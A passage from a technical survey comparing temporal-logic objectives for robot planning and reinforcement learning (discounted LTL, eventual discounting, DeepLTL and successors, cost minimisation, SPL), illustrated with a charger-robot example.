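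- F_γ p is worth γⁿ, where n is the first step at which p holds, or 0 if p never holds.
- G_γ p is worth 1 − γⁿ, where n is the first step at which p fails, or 1 if p never fails.
- X_γ p is worth γ if p holds at the next step, and 0 otherwise.
- "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.

A robot that breaks a rule late therefore scores better than one that breaks it early. The definition also handles nesting, so "keep going back to the charger" becomes G_γ F_γ charger. An absence from the charger that starts at step n and lasts m steps has a penalty of γⁿ(1 − γᵐ), and the formula's value is 1 minus the largest penalty. The robot whose gaps keep doubling satisfies plain GF charger, but with γ = 0.99 it scores only 0.75, while a robot that visits every 10 moves scores 0.91.

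But if the regular robot stops returning after its visit at step 1,000, it violates plain GF charger yet still scores 0.91. Its final absence is endless but begins so late that it counts as only 0.00004, compared with 0.086 for its first ordinary absence. Discounting rewards short gaps near the start, but whether the robot keeps returning later barely affects the score.

Combining goals can bring back the delay that discounting was meant to remove. Suppose the stairs between the hall and the charger take one step to cross, and the robot's task is F_γ charger ∧ G_γ ¬stairs, again with γ = 0.99. If the robot is on the stairs at step m and at the charger one step later, the task's value is the smaller of γᵐ⁺¹ and 1 − γᵐ. Crossing at once makes the second number almost 0. The robot gets the best value, 0.495, by waiting in the hall and getting onto the stairs at step 68. Alur and colleagues describe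 the same pattern for "eventually p and always q", where the best policy can be to keep q true until the two values meet and only then pursue p.

In that house no robot can fully meet both requirements, but the odd behaviour remains even if we add a safe route that takes 100 moves. A robot that uses this route never goes onto the stairs, and scores 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366. This is less than 0.495, so the planner waits in the hall and then breaks a rule that it could have kept. Almagor and his co-authors solve this problem by allowing undiscounted operators beside discounted ones. If the rule about the stairs has no discount, any step on them makes the task worth 0, and the robot takes the safe route. The version in Alur and colleagues doesn't allow this, because it requires every temporal operator to have a factor below 1.

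They show that discounted LTL turns into ordinary rewards when all the factors are equal. For any such formula there is a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the trace and pays out rewards, whose discounted total equals the value of the formula. The machine for F_γ charger pays 1 on the first arrival. One for G_γ ¬stairs pays 1 − γ at every step until the robot first touches the stairs, since

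(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − γⁿ.

Standard methods can then compute a best policy that needs only finite memory, though the amount may depend on γ. The robot in the hall has to count to 68 when γ = 0.99 and to nearly 7,000 when γ = 0.9999.

When a formula contains different discount factors, a best policy may need unlimited memory. Alur and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can always find a best policy in that case, even for a planner that knows all the probabilities. But they give an algorithm that learns a nearly best policy by trial and error. This is possible because a nearly best policy can ignore the distant future. With γ = 0.99, everything after step 459 can change the value of F_γ charger by less than 0.01.

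### What a learner can guarantee

Researchers also discount because an agent that has to learn how its surroundings work can get guarantees for discounted goals that it can't get for F charger.

The usual standard is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N trial moves, the learner must produce a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

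Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that F charger fails this standard. Their argument uses only two small worlds, which we can picture as two houses, each with two flaps in the hall. In one house the left flap leads to the charger and the right flap to a fall down the stairs, and in the other they are swapped. A push opens the flap it is aimed at with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The best policy is to keep pushing the correct flap, which gets the robot to the charger with probability 1, while pushing only the wrong flap gets it there with probability 0.

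Until a flap opens, the robot has no evidence about which house it is in. The probability that it sees one open within N pushes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a billion, the robot has a 0.1% chance of seeing a flap open in a million pushes, and otherwise it has to guess. A larger N does not solve this, because for any N, a small enough p makes the evidence just as unlikely.

The same argument works for "never go onto the stairs". Yang and colleagues show that an LTL formula has the PAC guarantee if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which every trace has definitely satisfied or violated it. F≤40 charger meets this condition because every trace has satisfied or violated it by step 40, but F charger does not, because a robot that has not reached the charger may still reach it later.

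A discounted goal has no such step, but it escapes the problem because slow flaps hardly matter. With γ = 0.99, pushing the correct flap for ever is worth

0.99p / (0.01 + 0.99p).

If p is below about one in 9,800, this is less than 0.01, so a wrong guess is within a tolerance of 0.01. If p is larger, about 45,000 pushes give the robot a 99% chance of seeing a flap open. The robot can therefore stop after about 45,000 pushes without knowing p.

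This guarantee doesn't help an owner who wants the robot to get there eventually, however long it takes. When p is one in a billion, half of the guesses still send the robot to the stairs in the end, and the learner counts as successful because the discounted goal gives almost no value to such a late arrival. Extra knowledge would help this owner more. Alur and colleagues mention methods with guarantees for plain LTL if the learner knows the smallest nonzero transition probability. In the hall, a robot that knew p was at least one in a thousand would need about 4,600 pushes to be 99% sure of seeing a flap open.

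### Discounting visits instead of moves

Some researchers regard the preference for speed as a defect, because it can make an agent less likely to satisfy its formula. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) introduces a discount that removes this preference.

Their example concerns repeated visits, as in GF charger. Action A lets the agent visit the charger on every second move. Action B lets it visit on every move with probability α, but otherwise the agent gets stuck and never visits. If each visit earns 1 and every move is discounted, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ). B is worth more whenever α exceeds 1/(1 + γ), which is just over one half when γ is near 1. The agent will therefore accept up to nearly a 50% risk of failure, although A is certain to satisfy the formula. In the two-route house, moving γ closer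 to 1 eventually makes the planner choose the safe route. Here it does not make the planner choose A, because B visits twice as often when it succeeds, whatever the value of γ.

Eventual discounting multiplies later rewards by γ after each visit to an accepting state of the automaton, rather than after each move. The time between visits therefore has no effect. A is worth 1/(1 − γ) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so A is better for every α below 1.

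Under eventual discounting, once the robot reaches the charger, the automaton for F charger stays in its accepting state "done", so the robot collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The total is the same whether it arrives at step 10 or after a tour of 116 days. The staircase route is worth 99, so the robot goes through the kitchen however long that takes. Eventual discounting therefore leaves efficiency unspecified, the gap that ordinary discounting was meant to close.

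Voloshin and colleagues also bound how much satisfaction probability their method can lose. The loss is at most

2 log(1/γ) × O,

where O is the average number of accepting visits on runs that fail, for whichever policy makes it largest. For F charger, a run that fails never reaches the accepting state, so O is 0 and nothing is lost. For GF charger, an agent may visit several times and then get stuck. If O is 5 and γ is 0.99, the loss is at most about 0.10. The bound concerns the policy that is best under eventual discounting, and finding that policy by trial and error still runs into the problem of the two flaps.

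An earlier scheme, from Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues' *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, kept a slight preference for speed. It uses one discount factor in accepting states and another, much closer to 1, everywhere else. As both approach 1, the value of a policy approaches its satisfaction probability. With any fixed pair of factors, an arrival at step t is still worth γᵗ, where γ is the factor closer to 1, so a faster route has a higher value than a slower one when their satisfaction probabilities are close enough.

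Bozkurt and colleagues keep that second factor below 1 so that the learning algorithm converges to the correct values. Without discounting, it can get stuck on values that are too high, like those of the hall and landing that led to each other. With a factor below 1, each pass lowers the inflated values a little until only the correct ones remain. As a side effect, their agent slightly prefers to finish sooner.

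### Agents trained to be quick

Unlike Voloshin et al., Jackermeier and Abate (2024) object in *DeepLTL* that eventual discounting gives the same return to every policy that reaches a goal, however many steps it takes. In practice, they write, people often prefer a more efficient policy even if it is slightly less likely to succeed. Their agent therefore discounts every step.

The DeepLTL agent can follow formulas it did not see in training. It trains on short random sequences of places to reach and places to avoid, and receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for entering a forbidden place. When it is given a formula, a program translates the formula into an automaton and lists the sequences that would satisfy the formula. The agent follows the sequence with the highest learned value.

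Jackermeier and Abate tested it in three simulated environments. LetterWorld is a grid of 7 × 7 cells with 12 letters, each in two places. ZoneEnv has a robot that steers and accelerates among eight coloured zones, which it senses by lidar. In FlatWorld, an agent moves across a plane where coloured regions overlap. They compared DeepLTL with two earlier agents. LTL2Action reads the structure of the formula with a neural network, while GCRL-LTL learns how to reach each place separately and plans a path through the automaton. These are averages over the complex tasks in two of the environments:

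| Agent | LetterWorld: success | LetterWorld: steps | ZoneEnv: success | ZoneEnv: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 62% | 29.9 | 62% | 334 |
| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 17.2 | 87% | 347 |
| DeepLTL | 99% | 10.2 | 93% | 227 |

DeepLTL was both more reliable and faster, except in FlatWorld, where it was more reliable on average but not always faster. On one FlatWorld task, DeepLTL took 37 steps and always succeeded, while GCRL-LTL took 18 steps and succeeded 64% of the time. The step counts include only successful runs, so an agent that succeeds mainly when the goal is near will look fast.

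We cannot tell from the experiments how much of the speed comes from discounting, because all three agents trained with the same discount factors. DeepLTL's advantage over the other two must come from other parts of its design, such as its ability to plan ahead. Given "visit blue, then green", GCRL-LTL, by contrast, may go to the nearest blue zone even if another blue zone is closer to green. A direct test would train DeepLTL once with ordinary discounting and once with eventual discounting. Jackermeier and Abate describe how to do this but leave the experiment for future work.

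The table of training settings lists discount factors of 0.94 for LetterWorld, 0.98 for FlatWorld and 0.998 for ZoneEnv. If we ignore the penalty for forbidden places, saving one step is worth up to a 6%, 2% or 0.2% risk of failure in these environments. Someone who tunes the discount factor to make training work well therefore also sets how much risk the agent should take to finish sooner.

### Later agents

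Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, present an agent called GenZ-LTL that pursues one subgoal at a time and treats places to avoid as a strict constraint instead of a penalty. It still discounts the reward for each subgoal, which they say encourages policies that take fewer steps. They compared it with DeepLTL on tasks from the earlier paper and on harder ones of their own:

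| Tasks | DeepLTL: success | DeepLTL: steps | GenZ-LTL: success | GenZ-LTL: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, earlier tasks | 87% | 7.5 | 98% | 7.2 |
| LetterWorld, harder tasks | 76% | 10.6 | 95% | 9.8 |
| ZoneEnv, earlier tasks | 91% | 220 | 99% | 255 |
| ZoneEnv, harder tasks | 87% | 505 | 98% | 409 |

On the earlier ZoneEnv tasks, GenZ-LTL is more reliable but slower than DeepLTL, so their ranking depends on how heavily the discount factor penalizes extra steps. If we assume each successful run takes the average number of steps, GenZ-LTL has a slightly higher discounted value at the training factor of 0.998 (0.595 versus 0.585), but DeepLTL has the higher value at 0.997. This rough calculation suggests that changing the discount factor by 0.001 can reverse the ranking.

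The LetterWorld results also show trained agents leaving "eventually" goals unfinished. DeepLTL violated the formula in almost none of its runs on the earlier tasks, yet 13% of the runs failed because they ended before the agent had finished. The success rate is lower than in the DeepLTL paper, possibly because Guo and colleagues removed the randomness from the agents' choices, which can leave an agent looping forever.

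GenZ-LTL has a safeguard against endless attempts. Guo and colleagues take the largest number of steps that any subgoal took at the end of training and add a margin. If the agent exceeds that limit, it switches to another subgoal that would also satisfy the formula. The limit is fixed, but it is based on the agent's own experience, so nobody has to guess it.

Pursuing one subgoal at a time has a cost when an early choice can ruin a later one. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, changed ZoneEnv so that all the green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one. They tested a new agent, StructLTL, which represents each step of a task as a short logical formula and takes later steps into account when it chooses an action. Three of their eight tasks of limited length in this environment require the agent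 to think ahead:

| Agent | Five other tasks: success | Steps | Three tasks needing foresight: success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% | 327 | 33% | 403 |
| DeepLTL | 92% | 211 | 85% | 268 |
| GenZ-LTL | 96% | 140 | 55% | 173 |
| StructLTL | 96% | 163 | 93% | 213 |

GenZ-LTL is the fastest in both groups, but it fails almost half the time on the tasks that need foresight, and the step counts exclude those failures. Jackermeier and colleagues attribute its speed to a hand-designed simplification of what the agent observes, which is not available in every environment. For example, the simplification does not apply in their simulated warehouse, where an agent moves crates and vases between regions. Over ten tasks there, StructLTL succeeded 93% of the time and took 213 steps on average, compared with 77% and 262 steps for DeepLTL.

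The 2026 paper's stated aim is to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, with no mention of speed. In training, though, the agent learns from discounted rewards and uses the resulting values to estimate how likely each way of doing the task is to succeed. A slow but certain plan can therefore look less likely to succeed than a quick and risky one.

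## Does minimising time or cost close the gap?

A planner can also keep the formula unchanged and minimise time or cost among the behaviours that satisfy it. In the two-route house with the gate across the stairs, this closes the gap. Every plan has to reach the charger, the quickest takes 10 moves, and the owner doesn't have to choose a deadline or a discount factor. But if the robot has to keep returning to the charger, or might never get there, "as quickly as possible" can mean several things that lead to different behaviour.

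For a single trip without risk, the planner labels each edge of its graph with a travel time and finds the path with the smallest total. Dijkstra's algorithm does this by exploring states in order of their travel time from the start. Using travel times also corrects the error breadth-first search makes on a coarse map, where it counts rooms instead of moves.

### The longest wait between visits

If the robot has to keep returning, every plan takes forever, so total time can't distinguish between plans. Smith, Tůmová and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Path Planning under Temporal Logic Constraints*, noted that many trajectories often satisfy the same specification, and that the model-checking tools of the time couldn't pick the best one. They wanted a robot to repeatedly gather and upload data, with the longest wait between uploads as short as possible.

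The mission can be any LTL formula combined with GF upload ("keep uploading"). If T(i) is the time of the i-th upload, the cost of a run is

C = lim sup (T(i + 1) − T(i)) as i → ∞.

The limit superior is the largest value that the gaps keep reaching or approaching, no matter how late in the run measurement starts. A run in which the gaps between uploads keep doubling satisfies GF upload, but its cost is infinite, so the planner rejects it.

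The fuller account, Smith, Tůmová and colleagues (2011), *Optimal path planning for surveillance with temporal-logic constraints*, gives the algorithm. It uses the product of map and automaton and looks for a loop that contains an accepting state:

1. Find the shortest travel time between every two upload states.
2. Draw a smaller graph with only the upload states, joined by edges with these times. For every two of them, find the route whose longest edge is as short as possible.
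3. For every accepting state f and every two upload states s₁ and s₂, consider the loop that goes from f to s₁, on to s₂ by the route just found, and back to f. Its cost is the larger of two numbers: the time from s₂ through f to s₁, and the longest edge between s₁ and s₂.
4. Choose the loop with the lowest cost, and add a shortest path to it from the start.

Suppose the robot needs 3 minutes to get from its last upload to the accepting state, 2 minutes from there to the next upload, and at most 4 minutes between any other consecutive uploads in the loop. The longest time between uploads is then 5 minutes.

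They tested the method with a miniature robot car on a network of taped roads, with three parking lots for gathering data and two for uploading it. Each mission changed the formula a little, and the planner minimised the longest stretch between uploads:

| Mission | Longest stretch between uploads | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep gathering and keep uploading | 6.23 m | 2.5 min |
| B: A, and gather between any two uploads | 6.23 m | 2.5 min |
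| C: B, and keep visiting all three gathering lots | 9.13 m | 3.6 min |
| D: C, and upload between any two gatherings | 9.13 m | 3.6 min |
| E: D, and visit the gathering lots in a fixed order | 9.13 m | 3.6 min |
| F: D, and avoid one road | 10.48 m | 4.1 min |
| G: D, and take one lot's data to a particular upload lot | 9.50 m | 3.7 min |

In the optimal plan for mission A, the car visited two upload lots in a row, so it had nothing new to upload at the second. A more sensible plan has the same cost, as mission B shows, but the objective did not favour it. Smith and colleagues removed the pointless upload by adding a requirement to the formula.

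Mission D had a similar problem. The planner returned a loop of six stretches between uploads, although three would have been enough. It minimises only the longest stretch, so adding shorter ones does not affect its objective. Smith and colleagues call removing the extra stretches an "aesthetic" change. That may be fair for data collection, but the extra driving might bother an owner who has to listen to it.

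If the mission only requires the robot to keep returning to the charger, the best plan by this measure is to dock and never leave, because the gap between visits is then a single step. The objective produces a non-trivial plan only when the formula also requires the robot to do work elsewhere.

### Averages over a run that never ends

In 50 trials of each manoeuvre, the car failed three times at turning left, once at turning right, three times at entering a parking lot and once at leaving one. The plan had no way to recover from such a failure, so the next step was to model the robot as an MDP.

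Ding and colleagues look for a policy with the lowest average cost per cycle among those that satisfy the formula with probability 1. A cycle ends each time the robot reaches the place it has to keep visiting. They divide the total cost by the number of cycles because dividing by the number of steps can reward idleness. A robot that repeats a low-cost action forever has a low cost per step, but it never completes a cycle, so its cost per cycle is infinite.

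In the paper's example, a robot repeatedly picks up an item and delivers it, using actions that cost 1, 5 or 10. The algorithm reduced the cost per pickup from 330 under the starting policy to 62.4. It is guaranteed to find the best policy only when every fixed rule for choosing actions makes the robot settle into a single recurring set of states. In other cases, it may stop at a policy that satisfies the formula but costs more than necessary.

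A long-run average ignores any finite delay at the start, which matters for the charger. If a robot spends its first ten million moves touring the house and then works efficiently for ever, its average over n moves approaches that of a robot that never toured as n grows. The policy for reaching the part of the model where the work takes place comes from Ding and colleagues' earlier planner, which maximises satisfaction probability and ignores time. Smith and colleagues' cost also ignores the start, but their algorithm takes a shortest path to the loop, and they describe a variant that includes the start in the cost.

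Averages can also bring back growing gaps. Svoreňová, Černá and Belta (2015), in *Optimal Temporal Logic Control for Deterministic Transition Systems With Probabilistic Penalties*, consider a robot that carries packages between two places and must return to its base infinitely often. The planner minimises the average cost per delivery. Suppose a delivery costs 10 and a trip to the base adds 20. A robot that visits the base after every k deliveries then has an average cost of

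(10k + 20)/k = 10 + 20/k.

Every increase in k lowers this average, so no fixed k is best. To get the average down to 10, the robot has to make more and more deliveries between visits to the base. Svoreňová and colleagues construct a strategy that proceeds in rounds. In each round, the robot first does what the formula requires and then repeats the lowest-cost delivery loop. The number of deliveries in round i grows at least in proportion to i, so if that loop bypasses the base, visits to the base become ever rarer. The formula still holds, because "infinitely often" sets no limit on the time between visits. Fixing k at 100 would give an average of 10.2 per delivery, 2% above the limit, and the robot would need only a counter.

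### Preferences among correct controllers

In *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009), Roderick Bloem, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Barbara Jobstmann applied the same idea to controllers that respond to an unpredictable environment. They start from the requirement that a response follows every request. Many controllers satisfy it, but people may prefer one that responds quickly and only when necessary. In their method, an automaton reads the run and assigns a number to each step, and the long-run average of these numbers measures how good the controller is. The designer can use several measures and rank them. The synthesis algorithm then improves a lower-ranked measure only where this doesn't make a higher-ranked one worse.

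The ranking can matter a lot. Suppose an owner calls the robot to the charger once every 1,000 steps, and the formula is G(call ⇒ F charger). The two measures are the share of steps on which a call is unanswered and the share of steps the robot spends on the charger without a call.

| Where the robot waits for calls | Call unanswered | On the charger without a call |
|---|---|---|
| On the charger | 0 | 0.999 |
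| In the next cell | 0.001 | 0 |
| In the living room, 10 moves away | 0.010 | 0 |

If prompt answers rank higher, the robot stays on the charger. If avoiding unnecessary visits ranks higher, it waits in the cell next to the charger. Neither ranking makes it wait in the living room, where the owner may have pictured it.

### When the robot might never arrive

Without the gate, the route past the staircase has an infinite expected time, because one run in a hundred never reaches the charger:

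0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × ∞ = ∞.

The kitchen route takes 40 moves, so a planner that minimises expected time chooses it. But if the kitchen also had a one-in-a-million chance of trapping the robot, every policy would have an infinite expected time, and the planner would rank a direct drive and a long detour around the house equally.

Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, explain that cost-minimising methods usually assume that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. Their own robots worked in offices where doors might be shut and a crowd could leave the robot stuck until someone helped it. They therefore rank three aims:

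1. Maximise the probability of completing the task.
2. If the task becomes impossible, make as much progress on it as possible.
3. Minimise the expected time for doing so.

Unlike a plain deadline, the second aim keeps the robot working after full success has become impossible. Lacerda and colleagues give each state of the automaton a distance from completion, based on how many conditions the robot still has to meet. For "visit both offices", the distance is 2 at the start, 1 after the robot visits either office and 0 after it visits both. A robot that finds one office locked can therefore still reduce the distance by visiting the other.

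In the two-route house, this ordering selects the kitchen route and rules out needless delay, because it ranks policies that both arrive with probability 1 by how long they take. The user doesn't have to supply a number. However, the planner will still take any detour, however long, to avoid any risk, however small, which suits only an owner who would never trade safety for time.

Lacerda and colleagues describe a less extreme 2013 method by Ding and others, which minimises cost while keeping the probability of success above a threshold set by the designer. With a threshold of 0.99 or lower, the robot can take the stairs. With a threshold of 0.995, a planner that may choose at random can send it past the staircase half the time, which lowers the average from 40 moves to about 25. This suits someone who accepts a fixed amount of risk and doesn't mind how much of it the robot uses.

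### Putting a price on a fall

A designer can make the expected cost finite by charging a fixed penalty for failure. Let a fall cost as much as D moves. The two routes then have equal costs when

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × D = 40,

which gives D = 3,010. Below that the planner takes the stairs, and above it the kitchen. At one move a second, 3,010 moves take about 50 minutes, so an owner who would rather wait an hour than have the robot fall should want it to go through the kitchen.

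Few people know their own value of D, but they may be able to say what risk of a fall would make the quick route just acceptable. If that risk is r, then D = 10 + 30/r. An owner who would accept one fall in a thousand trips has D = 30,010. The planner would then accept a kitchen route of up to 310 moves to avoid the 1% risk on the stairs, but would refuse one of 40,000.

If the penalty D is too low, the robot may give up. Kolobov and colleagues (2012) analysed a version in which the agent can pay D at any point and stop, which caps the cost of every situation at D. With D = 500 and the flap that opens on one push in a thousand, abandoning the charger has a lower expected cost than continuing to push, even though pushing would get the robot there with probability 1.

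The penalty also assumes that every move of delay costs the same. Expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, drops this assumption. The owner gives a value u(t) to arrival at step t and another to never arriving, and the planner maximises

Σ P(arrive at step t) × u(t) + P(never arrive) × u(never).

Setting u(t) = γᵗ and u(never) = 0 gives discounting. Setting u(t) to 1 up to step k and 0 afterwards gives a deadline, and setting u(t) = −t and u(never) = −D gives the fixed penalty. Owners can also differ in their attitude to uncertain arrival times. Under discounting, an even chance of 10 or 190 moves scores higher than a certain 100, while under the fixed penalty the two score the same. Someone who has to plan around the robot might prefer the certain 100. A penalty of t² instead of t would reflect this, since the certain trip's penalty would be 10,000 and the gamble's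 would average 18,100.

This flexibility requires the owner to supply a curve of values rather than the single number a deadline needs. The owner's preferences must also be consistent enough for such a curve to exist. The probability-first ordering doesn't fit the theory if delays can be arbitrarily long, because whatever finite value the owner gives to a fall, a long enough detour is worse than a small risk of falling.

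Lacerda and colleagues prefer time to discounted value because a discounted number of seconds has no obvious meaning in real life, whereas an owner can understand and check an expected time of 90 seconds.

### How navigation research measures efficiency

Researchers who test navigating robots also need a score that separates a direct trip from a wandering one. Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed the usual one, success weighted by path length (SPL), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018). For N test trips,

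SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

Sᵢ is 1 if trip i succeeds and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. In the two-route house the shortest path is 10 moves, so a successful trip of 10 moves scores 1, one of 40 moves scores 0.25 and one of 100 moves scores 0.1. If the robot was driving for the whole of the 116-day tour, that trip scores 0.000001. Scoring only whether the robot reached the goal would give all four trips a 1.

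The two measures can differ widely. In 2023, Naoki Yokoyama and colleagues tested VLFM, a system that searches an unfamiliar building for a named kind of object. In HM3D, a collection of digital scans of real buildings, it found the object in 52.5% of trials but had an SPL of 30.4%. Successful trips therefore scored an average of 0.58 (30.4 divided by 52.5). Some of the extra distance was unavoidable, because the robot had to search for the object, whereas the shortest path involves no searching.

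SPL would make a poor objective for the charger robot. The staircase route scores 0.99 on average and the kitchen route 0.25, so a planner that maximised SPL would take the stairs unless the risk of falling exceeded 75%. SPL also measures distance rather than time, so a robot that stands in the living room for a day and then drives straight to the charger gets a perfect 1.

### What a faster robot can damage

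A planner that minimises only time will sacrifice anything else to arrive slightly earlier. Suppose the robot can drive at one or two cells per step. The planner will choose the faster speed everywhere, including beside a toddler. Doubling the speed quadruples the robot's kinetic energy, so a collision can do more harm. The motor is also likely to be louder, and hard braking wears out the brakes and tyres sooner.

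The office robots show how an otherwise careful model can leave out such effects. In an example from Lacerda and colleagues, a corridor is more crowded at lunchtime, which raises the expected time for one stretch from 8.5 to 12 seconds and the chance of getting stuck from 10% to 40%. People in the corridor matter here only as a source of delay and failure, so the robot has no reason to avoid annoying them if it can get through.

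The designer can add a rule such as G(person_near ⇒ slow), which protects people but still lets the robot drive fast past a sleeping baby's door if its sensors don't detect the baby. The designer could instead add a cost w for the noise of each fast move. Covering two cells then costs 1 + w at the fast speed and 2 at the slow one, so the robot slows down only if w is greater than 1. Someone has to choose w, as well as a weight for wear, energy and anything else the owner cares about.

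The table below applies each repair to the two-route house without the gate.

| Method | Route chosen | What the user must supply | What remains unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the probability of F charger | Kitchen | Nothing | Any delay on the way |
| Deadline of k moves | Stairs for k from 10 to 39, kitchen from 40 | k | How the robot uses spare time |
| Prompt "eventually" | Kitchen | Nothing | How large the limit may be |
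| Battery with charge for 60 moves | Kitchen | Capacity and consumption | How the robot uses 20 spare moves |
| Credit for earliness in a window of T moves | Stairs, or kitchen if T is above 3,010 | T | A separate price for a fall |
| Discounting every move | Stairs at γ = 0.99, kitchen at γ = 0.9999 | γ | A separate price for a fall |
| Eventual discounting | Kitchen | γ | Any delay on the way |
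| Long-run average cost, with certain success | Kitchen | A cost for each action | Any delay before arrival |
| Probability first, then time | Kitchen, with no wasted moves | Nothing | When a detour is too long |
| Probability threshold, then time | Stairs up to 0.99, a random mix above that, kitchen at 1 | The threshold | The value of being safer than the threshold |
| Penalty of D moves for a fall | Stairs below D = 3,010, kitchen above | D | Whether some delays matter more than others |
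| Expected utility | Depends on the values | A value for each arrival time and for failure | Noise, wear and other effects without a value |
| SPL used as an objective | Stairs | The length of the shortest path | Time spent standing still, and a separate price for a fall |
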